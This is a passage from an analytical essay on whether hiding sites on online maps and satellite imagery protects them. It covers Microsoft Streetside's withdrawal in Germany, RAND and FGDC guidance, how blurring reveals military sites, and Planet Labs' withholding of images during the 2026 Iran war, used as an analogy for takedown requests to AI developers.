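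Microsoft had an interest in making the complaints sound few, and "a limited number" could mean five or five hundred. Its claim that no authority was behind them is easier to believe. The Bavarian authority would have had good reason to mention its own intervention, but it reported only that the service had been unavailable since May. Microsoft's account is therefore the more likely one, although the company did not say what had gone wrong, such as whether blurs were late, missing or on the wrong house.

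A few complaints could justify removing the pictures of all 31 areas, because a misplaced blur can be a sign of a wider fault. If a clerk had typed 41 instead of 14, Microsoft could have corrected that one house. But if a program had matched addresses to the wrong side of the road, the same fault would have exposed other people who had not yet looked. Microsoft could not tell from the complaint alone which had happened, and those people's houses would have stayed visible while it investigated. Taking everything offline ended the exposure immediately.

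Microsoft also had little to lose by withdrawing Streetside. When the company first announced the service, the law professor Thomas Hören told Deutsche Welle that "almost nobody" used Bing. Keeping the service risked a public fight like Google's.

Rechecking all 80,818 requests at five minutes each would have taken about 6,700 hours, which a team as large as the one Google hired could have finished in a week. Ten months after the shutdown, the Bavarian authority still did not know whether the service would return. The checking can't by itself explain such a long absence. Microsoft may have found a more serious fault, or decided that German street pictures were not worth the effort.

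### What happened to the pictures afterwards

Microsoft at first intended to bring Streetside back. Baumgärtner promised its return "as quickly as possible" in The Local's *Streetside taken down after privacy complaints*, and the camera cars kept operating, at the time in Cologne. But the period for advance objections had ended. Under its agreement with the Bavarian authority, Microsoft only had to accept new objections after publication, so anyone who had missed the deadline would have had to wait until their house appeared online to object. It is unclear whether German coverage ever returned.

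Google left its 20 cities online but stopped adding to them. Its cars had started driving in Germany again in March 2011, according to the data protection authority of another state, LfDI Baden-Württemberg (2013). Google said it was taking the new photographs to improve its ordinary map, for example by reading street names and checking whether shops still existed. A householder's objection kept a picture from the public but did not stop Google from taking pictures and using them itself.

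The EU's General Data Protection Regulation had begun to apply by the time Google published new German street pictures. In May 2020, the German data protection authorities adopted a resolution on street-level services, Datenschutzkonferenz's *Vorabwidersprüche bei StreetView und vergleichbaren Diensten* (2020). It accepts that a company may be able to rely on its "legitimate interests" to publish street views, including parts of façades and private land next to the road. The company may publish only the personal data it strictly needs, and must obscure faces and number plates.

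In July 2023, Google replaced its old German pictures with new ones. The blurs from 2010 did not carry over because they had been applied only to the old photographs. *Google Street View* (2024), a press release from German privacy researchers, warned tenants and owners that their earlier objections no longer counted and that they had to object again. Someone who objected in 2010 but not again could therefore have found their house on display 13 years later.

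Streetside itself disappeared from the Bing Maps website in 2025, apparently in stages. In *Bing Streetside discontinued?*, a discussion among OpenStreetMap volunteers, one user could still open it in Chrome but no longer in Firefox or Safari. The pictures remained available in an OpenStreetMap editing program. That December, a customer asked on Microsoft's support forum why the company had dropped the feature from Azure Maps, its replacement for Bing's business mapping service. In that thread, *Azure Maps and lack of features* (Baker, 2025), a former member of the maps team replied that the pictures were very expensive to take and store, that many were over ten years old, and that business customers hardly used them. The reply, a personal view rather than an official explanation, did not mention privacy or Germany.

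### Getting every house right

The second premise of the argument from maps to AI is that a provider can accurately handle large numbers of requests. Google's experience partly supports this, since it processed 244,000 objections with 200 extra staff and kept its service running. Microsoft received a third as many objections and passed the regulator's inspection, but withdrew its service less than five months after launch because of complaints about how it handled them.

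Blurring houses was also easier than meeting most requests an AI developer might receive. All the requesters wanted the same thing, and nobody had to judge whether a request was justified. The requesters checked the work themselves, since each could look up one house and see whether it was blurred. A ministry that asked an AI developer to withhold facts about a base could not check the result by looking in one place.

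When Microsoft lost confidence in its handling of individual houses, it protected everyone who had objected by withdrawing the whole service. This also removed the pictures of houses whose residents had not objected, about 97 per cent of households going by Google's figures. Microsoft could accept this loss because few Germans used Bing. The same step would be much harder for the developer of a widely used AI model, because it would end every unrelated use along with the disputed answers.

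## Whether hiding a site protects it

The third premise of the argument from maps to AI is that hiding a site prevents enough harm to outweigh what users lose. In Germany the loss was easy to see, since everyone who used Bing's pictures could no longer see the bases and, later, the streets. The benefit is harder to establish, because an attacker who cannot find something on one map may find it on another, or go and look.

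### What one map adds for an attacker

The benefit of hiding something depends on its marginal value, which is what it gives an attacker beyond other available sources. Let *p* be the probability that an attack succeeds when the attacker can use every source, and *q* the probability when they can use every source except this map. The marginal value of the map is *p* − *q*.

Suppose an intruder must know where a depot's back gate is to get in, and has a 0.30 probability of succeeding with a map that shows it. If the gate is visible from a public footpath, the probability without the map might be 0.29, so the map adds only 0.01. If trees hide the gate and no other source shows it, the probability without the map might be 0.05, so the map adds 0.25, even though the intruder needs the same information in both cases.

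After the attacks of September 2001, American agencies removed map data from their websites hurriedly and with little guidance. RAND's *Mapping the Risks* (2004), prepared for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, examined how much of this data would have helped an attacker. One group of researchers worked out what attackers need to know. They invented attacks on infrastructure, military and cultural targets, based partly on the past habits of real organisations, and estimated the damage. A second group searched more than 5,000 federal websites and found 465 programmes and offices that published map data. From these it picked 629 datasets that seemed especially likely to contain sensitive details about particular sites.

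Working on their own, the data experts first judged that 493 of the datasets, or 78 per cent, might contain something relevant. They then went through the datasets again with the targeting experts. No dataset received the top rating, which was for information without which an attack could not take place. Thirty-six, or 5.7 per cent, received the next rating, for information that was useful but not necessary. Another 205 had a small chance of adding to an attacker's general knowledge, including the Toxics Release Inventory, in which the Environmental Protection Agency publishes what factories emit.

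The researchers also looked for other sources of the same information, including trade journals, local governments' maps and what visitors could see from the road. Fewer than 1 per cent of the 629 datasets, or at most six, were both useful and hard to replace. The agencies had already taken these offline or put them behind passwords.

The drop from 78 per cent to 6 partly reflects a stricter standard, because the first estimate included anything that might be relevant. But it also suggests that people who know the data well can greatly overestimate its use to an attacker if they do not know how attacks work. An official who draws up a list of sites to hide could make the same mistake. The share among all federal map data was probably even lower, because the researchers had deliberately picked datasets that looked sensitive.

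The ratings were expert judgements, and RAND warned that they did not rule out a benefit to attackers. The study also left out compilation, which means combining separately harmless facts into a sensitive result. An AI system with retrieval can do this quickly. The findings also depend on the kind of attacker the study considered. A terrorist in the United States can choose among thousands of targets and visit them beforehand. If the plans of one building are unavailable, the terrorist can attack another, or use a larger bomb that needs less precise placement. A militia that wants to shell a particular foreign camp has fewer alternatives. Even for terrorists, RAND made an exception for weak points that are not obvious, such as a single installation on which much of a power grid depends.

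### A procedure for deciding what to hide

A year later, the Federal Geographic Data Committee, which coordinates the American government's map data, drew on the study in its *Guidelines for Providing Appropriate Access to Geospatial Data* (2005), which sets out a 14-step decision procedure. The procedure first establishes who may decide. An organisation that did not produce the data follows the producer's instructions, and if there are none, it may presume that no restrictions apply. A map company that licensed its pictures from a survey firm would stop here. An organisation that produced the data, or paid someone to produce them, continues with three questions.

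- **Are the data useful for choosing a target or attacking it?** The existence of a facility at a particular place does not count as sensitive, and neither does its general layout. Specific and timely details do, such as when the guards change shift or where a pipeline has unsecured valves.
- **Is the information unavailable elsewhere?** Other sources include telephone books, engineering manuals, old maps and simple observation. The committee notes that, according to most experts, attackers visit their intended targets in person.
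- **Do the security costs of publishing outweigh the benefits to society?** The benefits include those to users whom the producer may never have met.

The organisation hides something only if the answer to all three questions is yes. It first tries to change the data, for example by deleting a column or lowering a picture's resolution, and then asks the same questions about the changed version. If no change is good enough, it can use managed access, releasing the data only to approved users such as fire brigades.

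Brackmoor, a fuel depot invented for this example, stands beside a public road outside a town. A mapping agency's file on it contains its position, a sharp aerial photograph, the location of the one valve that shuts off every tank, and the times the guards change.

The position fails at the first question because the existence of a depot at a known place, which the agency publishes, is not sensitive. Neither is the rough arrangement of the tanks, which drivers can see from the road.

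The first question favors hiding the valve, since an attacker could use it to do much more damage. The second depends on whether the information is available elsewhere in town. If the depot's owner once submitted a drawing of the pipes with a planning application, and the library keeps a copy, the agency has no reason to hide the valve. If no such drawing exists, the agency asks who needs the information. The fire brigade does, but few other people do, so the agency deletes the valve from the public file and gives the fire brigade the full version.

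The guards' hours are useful to an intruder. Someone could learn them by watching the gate for several nights, but that is difficult and risks discovery, so the agency would probably treat them as hard to observe. Because the public also has no obvious use for them, the agency removes them.

The photograph is the hardest item to handle. It may show the roof of the valve house and a path worn by patrols. The agency could blur those details and leave the tanks visible, but according to the guidelines, a visible difference in a picture may draw attention to the sensitive area. Blurring the entire depot would avoid pointing to the valve house, but it would also hide many things the agency had just decided were harmless.

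The procedure can fail when several organisations use it separately. Suppose five websites show the valve. Each finds that the other four show it, concludes that hiding it would be pointless, and leaves it up, even though an attacker would lose the information if all five removed it. The committee recognises this problem and advises organisations with similar data to consult each other. A few agencies in one country could do this, but it would be much harder for all the companies that sell satellite pictures.

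The third question also requires a comparison between things that nobody measures in the same unit. RAND found no accepted method for putting a value on public access to map data. Some invented figures show what such a comparison involves. Suppose that a successful attack on Brackmoor would cause 500 million euros of damage, and that blurring the photograph lowers the probability of one from 0.0010 to 0.0009 per year. The expected saving is

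0.0001 × 500,000,000 = 50,000 euros per year.

If 10,000 people each lose 10 euros' worth of use from the photograph, the blur costs 100,000 euros and is not worth it. In a war, the same blur might lower the probability of an attack from 0.20 to 0.19. That would save 5 million euros a year, so the agency should blur the photograph even though its content has not changed.

Anyone making such an estimate has to get the risk roughly right. The committee cautions that security organisations tend to overstate the risk and overlook other sources of the same information, and these organisations often make the takedown requests.

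### How a mask can reveal a site

In these calculations, blurring at worst has no effect. But it can make an attack easier, because anyone who sees a grey patch in farmland learns that somebody wanted to hide the place. This is called signalling by masking.

Blurring sensitive sites can make them much faster to find. Turkey and Israel together cover about 800,000 square kilometres. Someone looking for military sites in unblurred images has to zoom in far enough to recognise a bunker. At ten seconds per square kilometre, the search would take more than 2,200 hours, or over a year of full-time work. A large blurred patch is recognisable from much further out. If each view covers 100 square kilometres and also takes ten seconds, a search for such patches would take about 22 hours.

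In 2018, Matt Korda, a researcher at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), searched Yandex Maps, Russia's leading map service, for blurred patches and then found the same places in Google Earth. FAS reported that Yandex had blurred particular sites in only two countries, Israel and Turkey. Google's images of Israel were fairly coarse because of a US limit on resolution, but they were not blurred, so Korda could often tell what Yandex had hidden. Analysts call this method "tipping and cueing", in which one source shows where to look and another shows what is there.

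Korda listed more than 300 sites, including airfields, ports, nuclear facilities, munitions bunkers and small buildings in the middle of cities. He had earlier located four Israeli Patriot air-defence batteries from the interference their radars caused, and Yandex had blurred all four, which confirmed his findings.

Korda's search could find only the sites the provider had blurred, so it cannot establish his conclusion that the blurring revealed every significant military facility in both countries. He would have needed an independent list to know what was missing. Some of the 300 sites were also not secret, including Incirlik, a large Turkish air base that American forces have used for decades, so blurring them disclosed little. Blurring a nondescript building in a city block discloses more, because it shows that the building matters.

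Yandex replied that it had to comply with local regulations and that its map of Israel conformed to the Israeli government's own public map "as it pertains to the blurring of military assets and locations". Korda then examined the official map. FAS's *Israel’s Official Map Replaces Military Bases with Fake Farms and Deserts* reports that the government had covered some sites with white or black patches, but had usually pasted farmland or desert over them. In one case it had copied a distinctive piece of desert from only five kilometres away. If Yandex took its list of sites from this map, as its statement suggests, it turned edits that a casual viewer might have missed into blurs that anyone could spot. Korda quoted no comparable explanation for Turkey.

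In 2018, Yandex blurred nothing in Russia itself. By June 2026, it had blurred 119 places near the country's western border, according to a count by the broadcasters SVT, DR and NRK and the news outlet Delfi. Euromaidan Press' *Russian maps blurred 119 of Russia’s own military sites* reports that the journalists worked out the purpose of all but three. The places included 29 air bases, 31 arms industry sites and four nuclear-weapons sites. The journalists used a tool for analysing satellite pictures, so they did not have to scroll through the map as Korda had. One of the 119 places was a lingerie shop, according to InternetUA's *Yandex почав приховувати військові об’єкти в Росії* (2026). A government could have harmless places blurred to make such searches less reliable, but it would need a great many to outnumber the real sites.

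In 2007, Malaysia's defence minister, Najib Razak, told a member of parliament that the government would not ask Google to blur military facilities, because blurred sites would stand out from the surrounding picture and be easy to identify. In his written reply, quoted in Ogle Earth's *Malaysia won’t ask Google to blur satellite imagery* (2007), he also pointed out that the satellite pictures were on sale around the world.

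In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "attention hazard" for cases in which drawing attention to certain facts or ideas increases a risk, even if they are already known. An adversary can't examine every possible target and method, so a hint about which ones deserve attention is valuable. Bostrom added that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal something may infer that it is worth having. Unlearning may give a similar hint by leaving traces in an AI model from which someone could tell what its developer removed.

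A request can draw attention even before the provider acts on it. In October 2012, Taiwan's defence ministry announced that it would ask Apple to blur sensitive installations. According to *Taiwan to ask Apple to blur sensitive military images* (2012), the newspaper *Liberty Times* had just printed a picture of a top-secret radar base that it had downloaded with an iPhone 5. Schneier (2012), in *"Ask Nicely" Doesn't Work as a Security Mechanism*, quoted a commentator who found it odd that the ministry had gone to the press before making a formal request. Readers around the world now knew that Apple's map showed the base, before Apple had a chance to change it. The newspaper had already published the picture, though, so the ministry could not have undone that by refusing to comment.

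The ministry wanted Apple to follow Google and show sensitive facilities only in low resolution, according to the Times Colonist's *Taiwan asks Apple to blur radar sites*. Lowering the resolution of a large area reveals less about where a site is than blurring the site alone. The old American limit on pictures of Israel, for instance, applied to the whole country, so a coarse picture of one valley did not suggest that the valley contained anything sensitive. But hiding a site this way also means obscuring land that has nothing to do with it, so people who used the map for farming, planning or research got coarser pictures too.

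Blurring a site on one map service also gives people a reason to look for it on another. In 2018, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) described an old Dutch law that required Dutch companies to blur military and royal sites in their satellite pictures. One supplier altered a picture of Volkel Air Base after Hans Kristensen of FAS had bought it. Someone who found a Dutch base blurred on one service could look for it on another that used pictures from foreign companies, which the law didn't cover.

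### Masks that are hard to see

A provider can try to avoid signalling that a site is hidden by making the mask look like part of the landscape, as Israel did on its official map. Yandex adopted this method in 2026. Meduza's *Yandex digitally added forest to maps to hide Russian military sites* (2026) reports that the Finnish broadcaster Yle found copied pieces of forest covering a military installation near Kronstadt, where Russia stations missile batteries.

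Pasted forest may fool someone who has no reason to be suspicious, but it is less likely to fool someone who compares several maps. Google, Apple and Microsoft all had pictures from before April 2026 that showed the batteries. A program could compare Yandex's pictures with another company's and flag every place where one shows trees and the other shows buildings. Some places would differ only because forests were felled or buildings put up between the dates of the two pictures, but an analyst could check those by hand. The result would be a list much like Korda's.

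False scenery also does more harm to ordinary users than a blur does, because a hiker or surveyor will believe a fake forest but will know to look elsewhere if the area is blurred. The American guidelines rule out false scenery, telling organisations not to put disinformation in map data and to document any change they make. Documenting changes is fair to users, but it again reveals that there was something to hide.

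### When hiding does help

Korda accepts that masking once worked. Before high-resolution satellite pictures became common, a government that obscured a base in an aerial photograph might have altered the only picture outsiders could get. He thinks most masking is needless today because other companies sell or give away pictures of the same places. When the Nordic journalists asked him about Yandex, he added that hostile states can use their own military satellites.

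According to Meduza, the Finnish military expert Marko Eklund saw no operational sense in hiding the Kronstadt site from Ukraine and Western armed forces, because they do not depend on Yandex. He thought the Russian authorities might simply require Yandex to hide certain places.

Johan Huovinen, a lieutenant colonel who teaches strategy at the Swedish Defence University, told SVT that the blurring was meant to make it harder for Ukraine to choose targets. According to InternetUA, he said that military planners study a site's building types, antennas and other equipment, and that Russia probably does not want to reveal this. On this view, the blur can be useful even if the enemy knows exactly where the site is.

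A Russian court reasoned along these lines in December 2024, when it ordered Yandex to hide the oil refinery at Ryazan. Ukraine had already struck the refinery several times, so the order could not have been meant to conceal its location. According to The Record, the order covered pictures of workshops, compressor stations and tank areas. Demokraatti's *Selvitys* (2026) reports that the prosecutor had argued the pictures made the refinery too vulnerable to attack. A long-range drone carries a limited amount of explosive, so the damage it does depends heavily on which part of a plant it hits.

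The order to blur the refinery on Yandex achieved nothing if Ukraine's planners already had a sharp picture of it. Even a picture several years old would do, because a refinery's layout changes so slowly. UNITED24 Media's *Yandex Hides All Four Cloud Data Centers on Maps* reports that Yandex was equally late in October 2026, when it blurred its four cloud data centres after a drone had struck one of them. Anyone who had saved the earlier pictures could still use them, and others could tell from the blurs which buildings Yandex was worried about.

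The case for hiding a site is stronger against attackers who have no satellites, no money for pictures and little training. Admiral Arun Prakash, then head of the Indian navy, was unconcerned when Google Earth appeared because such information had "always been available for payment", as he told the defence blog Livefist. The head of the Indian army objected to it. Prakash's argument works for foreign navies, which could always afford the pictures. It works less well for a small armed group, because free pictures remove the price, the order form and the supplier who might ask questions, all of which can be real obstacles to such a group.

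### The pictures in Basra

This seems to have happened in southern Iraq. In January 2007, the *Daily Telegraph* reported that British troops in Basra had found insurgents with printed Google Earth pictures of the troops' bases. One set of prints included the precise latitude and longitude of a camp. Google then replaced its pictures of the area with ones from before the war, according to an article reposted in *Mumbai Terrorists Used Google Earth to Plot Attacks* (locomotivebreath1901, 2008). Google publicly confirmed only that it was in contact with the military in Iraq.

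The old pictures were less conspicuous than a blur because they were real photographs of the city. They also hid information that an attacker could use. Anyone in Basra could find out where the British were, but someone firing a mortar over the wall would gain from knowing which parts of a camp held tents and which held solid buildings. Pictures from before the war could not show tents put up since. Replacing the images is also consistent with Google's later statement to Herrman that it had never *blurred* an image at a government's request.

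The prints show that insurgents used the pictures, or planned to, but not how much difference the pictures made. The insurgents might have aimed just as well with a description from someone who had worked on the base, and those who already had prints could keep them after Google changed its map. A few weeks later, Peter Fleischer, a privacy lawyer at Google, discussed such finds in *Terrorists are using Google Earth* (2007). He acknowledged that governments sometimes asked the company to remove or degrade pictures, and questioned whether this was the right approach.

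The attack on Mumbai in November 2008 is weaker evidence for hiding sites. The one gunman the police captured said his group, too, had used Google Earth in planning. But the gunmen attacked public places that were already on printed maps, as the article in the repost points out, so masking those places could have hidden little that they needed.

To measure the effect of such pictures, a researcher would have to compare attacks on bases before and after a map company published sharper images of them, using bases whose images stayed the same as a control. The accuracy of the attacks would be more informative than their number, because a picture helps attackers aim but does not give them a reason to fire. Even then, a map company may update its pictures of a city because of fighting there, which would make the pictures look more dangerous than they are. A simple comparison would also have been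 misleading in Basra, because British troops left most of their bases in the city during 2007 and attacks on those bases would have stopped whatever Google's map showed.

### Existence, location, layout and current activity

An attacker may want to know that a site exists, where it is, how it is laid out or what is happening there now. Masking affects these very differently, and much of the disagreement about it comes from treating them as one piece of information.

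A mask is worst at hiding that a site exists, because both the request and a visible blur disclose it. Pasting other scenery over the site could work in principle, but only if every service with a good picture did so before anyone had looked. A government with a secret site may do better to say nothing and camouflage it on the ground, which affects every camera overhead, whoever owns it. When Taiwan's defence ministry asked Apple to blur a radar, it conceded that the military should try camouflage as well, though the radar's height of ten storeys would have made that difficult.

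Location is almost as difficult to hide. A mask around a known perimeter shows where the perimeter is, and anyone can read off the coordinates of its centre. A provider can make a location less exact in a database, for example by moving a point at random or replacing it with a larger area, but in a picture the roads and fields around the mask still show where the site is.

Masking is best at protecting a site's layout, even when everyone knows where the site is. The protection lasts only if other good pictures are unavailable or the attacker does not know how to find them. Masking also has to begin early, because buildings stay where they are and a picture taken before the blur may remain useful for decades. For example, the picture of Taiwan's radar on Apple's map was probably about a year old, but the radar is large and fixed in place.

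Information about current activity, by contrast, goes out of date quickly. A photograph of aircraft on a runway may be worthless to an attacker the next day. Online maps therefore reveal little current activity even without masks, because their pictures are often one to three years old. At Kronstadt, for example, the missile batteries were gone in the pictures that Google, Apple and Microsoft had from after April 2026. Yle suggested that Russia had moved them, which is easy to do with mobile launchers. Someone who relied on an older picture would have aimed at an empty position. The Insider notes, however, that fixed positions remain visible in other satellite operators' pictures.

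To follow activity, an observer needs a series of recent pictures. Meduza's *Open-source analysts have found that Russia is building roads and clearing forests* (2026) describes how analysts have used such pictures to track new military facilities and reopened airfields near Russia's borders with Estonia and Finland, though the pictures do not show whether Russia is preparing an invasion. Blurring a public map does not affect these pictures, because they come from satellite companies that regularly sell new ones. To hide current activity, a government has to stop or delay the new images, as some have done in wartime. A short delay can be enough, because a battery that moves every three days will have left the position shown in a picture released after a week.

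The third premise is therefore true of maps only under fairly narrow conditions. The site must have a layout that an attacker could use and could not easily get elsewhere, and its location must already be so well known that masking it reveals nothing new. German barracks met the condition about location. They met the condition about layout only if neither Google nor the sellers of aerial photographs offered equally sharp pictures of the same bases in 2012. If either did, the blurring mainly inconvenienced Bing users.

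Deciding whether to hide a site also means considering people with legitimate reasons to locate it. RAND gives the example of people who live or work near a chemical plant and need to know where it is so they can avoid it. Masking the site removes the image for all of them, while a determined attacker has the strongest reason to find another.

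## Government requests and who checks them

A ministry that asks a company to hide a site usually knows more about the danger than the company, but it may also want to hide a mistake. The fourth premise of the argument from maps to AI is that someone can check whether such a request is justified. Some legal forms of request are much easier to check than others.

### Orders, licence conditions and requests

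A government can order a company to withhold pictures if a law gives it that power. The company must obey, but it can argue in court that the government has exceeded its power. A licence condition takes effect earlier, because the company accepts it in return for permission to operate. A request has no legal force, so the company may refuse. If it agrees, the decision is legally its own, which leaves a court with little to review.

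The US government can use all three with American satellite companies. Their licences include "shutter control", a provision that lets the government order them to withhold pictures for national security, according to *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*. Because the order goes to a satellite company rather than a newspaper, the constitutional protection of the press hardly limits it. Under a 2020 update to the law, a restriction must cover the "smallest area" and last for the "shortest period necessary".

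The US government has never formally used shutter control. When the war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, the Pentagon instead bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in high resolution. The government doesn't have to justify such a purchase on security grounds, but buying up the supply works only while few companies sell images. Asking a company to restrict its images costs less, and the government doesn't have to show that it has chosen the smallest area or the shortest period.

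A company may find it hard to refuse an important customer's request. Ballinger and Toombs (2026), in *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn't Want You to See*, argue that American satellite companies listen to Washington because it is their biggest customer. Planet Labs, the company in the dispute described below, earned 17 million dollars from commercial customers in the quarter it reported in June 2026, according to Alta Grove's *Planet reports 42% increase in Q1 revenue* (2026). KeepTrack puts Planet's total revenue two quarters earlier at 81.3 million dollars, so governments probably provide about four-fifths of its income. Many of these governments are European, but Washington also licenses American satellites, which gives it influence that other customers lack.

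### Planet Labs and the war with Iran

Planet runs more than 200 satellites, which together can photograph most of the Earth's land once a day. News organisations relied heavily on its pictures after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and Iran struck back at American bases in the Gulf. On 2 March, for example, CNN published a satellite picture of a smoking operations centre in Kuwait where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members. The Pentagon had not yet given details of the strike.

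On 6 March, Planet began delaying new images of the Gulf states and neighbouring conflict zones by 96 hours. Customers had normally received them almost at once. The delay did not apply to Iran, and Planet did not say whether the American authorities had asked for it (Al-Monitor, 2026).

A few days later, Planet lengthened the delay to 14 days and extended it to all of Iran and to nearby allied bases. CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* dates Planet's note to customers to 9 March. *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (Arana, 2026) reports that Vantor, the other big American satellite company, was by then also delaying or blocking pictures of the region.

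On 4 April, Planet told its customers that the US government had asked all satellite imagery companies to "voluntarily implement an indefinite withhold of imagery" in the region. Planet agreed and backdated the measure to 9 March. Under the 14-day rule, customers should already have had access to pictures taken up to about 21 March, so backdating apparently removed nearly two weeks of released pictures. Customers could keep any copies they had downloaded. Shakil (2026), in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*, reported that Planet expected the policy to last until the conflict ended.

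Under the new managed-access arrangement, Planet would release pictures case by case, for urgent and "mission-critical" needs or in the public interest, according to the email quoted by The Wire (2026). In June, Planet's chief executive, Will Marshall, complained that people had mischaracterised the policy. He told investors that all "core customers" still had immediate access and that the delay applied to publication. Alta Grove also reports that he said media clients received pictures as needed, where this caused no security problem. If Marshall was right, the policy mainly affected people who wanted to publish the pictures.

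Planet restored customers' access to its pictures of Iran in early July. The restored pictures cover almost 800 places, according to InternetUA's *Супутник показав ступінь пошкодження військових і ядерних об’єктів Ірану* (2026), which relays a BBC report. Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* (2026) puts the number of pictures at about 250,000. Planet's satellites kept photographing Iran during the nearly four months when customers could not see the pictures, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026).

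The BBC used the pictures to study the areas around Bushehr and Isfahan and found wrecked hangars, munitions depots and shipyards. In some areas that OpenStreetMap's volunteers had marked as military, almost every building was gone.

The United States resumed its attacks on 7 July, and American companies were restricting pictures of the Middle East in the autumn too. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) reports that by mid-November the limits covered large parts of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon. On 30 November, Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) described Planet's restrictions in similar terms. Neither article gives a date for any return of the limits after July. The pictures the BBC described in July were of Iran, so the limits on Gaza and Lebanon may never have ended. Some pictures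 still became public, including one in Abdel-Ghani's article that Planet took of a Saudi airport on 18 September.

On 2 December, NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) reported that the House Intelligence Committee had asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole industry. Regulation could replace requests with rules that people could read, but it could also give officials more control over what the companies sell.

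### How well the reason fits the restriction

Planet said it wanted to keep adversaries from using its pictures to target allied soldiers and civilians. American officials feared that Iran would use the pictures to target American bases. This fear was reasonable, because Iran was firing missiles and drones at those bases throughout March.

The reason supports a short delay better than an indefinite one, because pictures of aircraft and mobile batteries go out of date quickly. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that a two-week delay "solves the targeting problem", and that he was not sure the indefinite one did. Iran could find fixed buildings in older pictures that no delay affected.

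Lair's argument leaves out one military use of a longer delay, which is to keep an attacker from seeing what its missiles hit. If a picture shows a radar still in ruins after three weeks, Iran can aim the next missile at something else, and if the radar is standing, Iran can try again. Hiding damage therefore protects a base for as long as the damage lasts.

Hiding damage also protects a government from embarrassment. Lair suspected this was the real motive, since satellite pictures had revealed dead schoolgirls and American casualties. Bill Greer, who once worked for the company that is now Vantor, also thought the administration wanted to restrict the public's view of the war. Neither had evidence of what officials intended. A picture of a ruined American radar would both help Iran and embarrass the Pentagon, so the picture alone doesn't show why officials would want it hidden.

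The restricted area is better evidence of the aim. Abdel-Ghani points out that it came to include places where American forces are not officially stationed, which would make little sense if the aim were only to protect Americans. But Planet had spoken of "allied" personnel, and Israeli soldiers were in Gaza and southern Lebanon, so the stated reason could cover almost any part of the region where a friendly army was fighting.

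### Pictures from Russia, China and Iran

CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used pictures from any American company. Iran had its own, and in the spring it published pictures of more than a hundred strikes on sites controlled by the United States and its partners. Several news organisations reported that it also received targeting data from Russia and pictures from China. On 8 May, the United States sanctioned three Chinese companies for supplying Iran with satellite pictures. One had built and launched a satellite that Iran acquired in 2024, and another, MizarVision, had published pictures of American military activity during the war. SatNews' *Russian Satellite Imagery Assists Iranian Targeting of U.S. Military Facilities*, from September 2026, suggests that the Russian help continued.

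If these pictures were as good as Planet's, then Planet's added little for Iran. Kevin O'Connell, who has headed the US Office of Space Commerce, likewise said in December that China could easily supply pictures of the areas that American companies had restricted. But Planet is the only commercial company that photographs most places every day, so its pictures might still have shown an Iranian planner something that a Chinese picture from the previous week did not. Iran also had to rely on Russia and China to keep helping.

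As with the valve on five websites, the sanctions and the restrictions make more sense together. The US government may have been trying to cut off every source it could. It could request restrictions from American companies and impose sanctions on Chinese ones, but it had no comparable leverage over the Russian government.

The restrictions also gave foreign customers a reason to find other suppliers. Kelevitch (2026), in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*, describes how Gulf states turned to their own satellites and to partners such as Turkey and Pakistan after learning that Washington could have their access to images cut off. Kelevitch doubts that this made them independent, because the new satellites rely on Finnish technology or Chinese rockets. But American companies lose the sales even if the Gulf states still depend on other countries. Each lost customer also makes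 the next American request less effective, because it will affect fewer of the images in use.

### The evidence that journalists lost

On the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about 175 people, most of them children. President Trump denied that the United States was involved. Reporters at the *New York Times*, the BBC, Bellingcat and other organisations used satellite pictures to show that a precision weapon had struck the school, and videos to identify the weapon as probably an American Tomahawk missile. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) adds that, according to later press reports, a US military investigation also found the United States responsible.

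The reporters had their pictures because the strike happened before the restrictions began. If the missile had hit the school on 10 March, Planet would have withheld its pictures, first under the 14-day delay and then under the indefinite one. The public might not have seen them until July.

Benjamin Strick, an investigator who works with public sources, told CJR that the crucial time for independent checking is the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while the sides still dispute what happened. Planet's first delay, of 96 hours, was longer than that. Carlos Gonzalez of Bellingcat said that a two-week delay mainly limited how sure investigators could be early on, and that they would have to qualify their findings until they could see the site.

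Journalists also found substitutes. They bought pictures from Airbus for a few hundred dollars each, or used free but less detailed ones from Copernicus, the European Union's Earth-observation programme. The *Washington Post* counted the damage to American bases using pictures that Iran had published. Its reporters worked out the locations of 128 of them and checked 109 against Copernicus pictures. They found 217 damaged structures and 11 damaged pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites, far more than the government had acknowledged.

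Iran chose which pictures to publish, and it had a strong incentive to show successful strikes. The *Post* used older pictures from Planet to find ten damaged structures that Iran's pictures did not show. Evan Hill, one of the reporters, would normally have used recent American pictures, which would have given a more precise count. The restriction left the American public partly dependent on Iran for information about the US military's losses.

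### Restrictions with published terms

The United States also asked for European satellite pictures to be delayed, and its request is on public record. According to Council of the European Union (2026), American authorities approached the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, through diplomatic channels on 26 May 2026. On 13 July, the Council decided to delay pictures from the Copernicus satellites Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 by 24 hours. Geoawesome (2026) reports that the delay applied only to a specific area in the Sea of Oman and that the Council published its decision the next day.

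The one-day delay suits the danger. Sentinel-2's pictures are too coarse to show much of a building, but they can show a large ship. A ship sailing at 15 knots covers about 670 kilometres in 24 hours, so a day-old picture is of little use for aiming at it. Journalists go without pictures only for the first day after a strike. But the decision took seven weeks, which is too slow for a danger that may pass within days. Al Arabiya's *EU grants us request to delay satellite images’ release* (2026) notes that the fighting had restarted in the meantime.

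South Korea publicly set its terms for letting Google take detailed Korean map data out of the country. In 2016, the government rejected an earlier application after Google refused to mask sensitive sites in its satellite images. In February 2026, it approved the export on conditions such as the use of state-processed images. Anyone can check on Google's map that Korean coordinates no longer appear, and critics of the deal can see what each side got.

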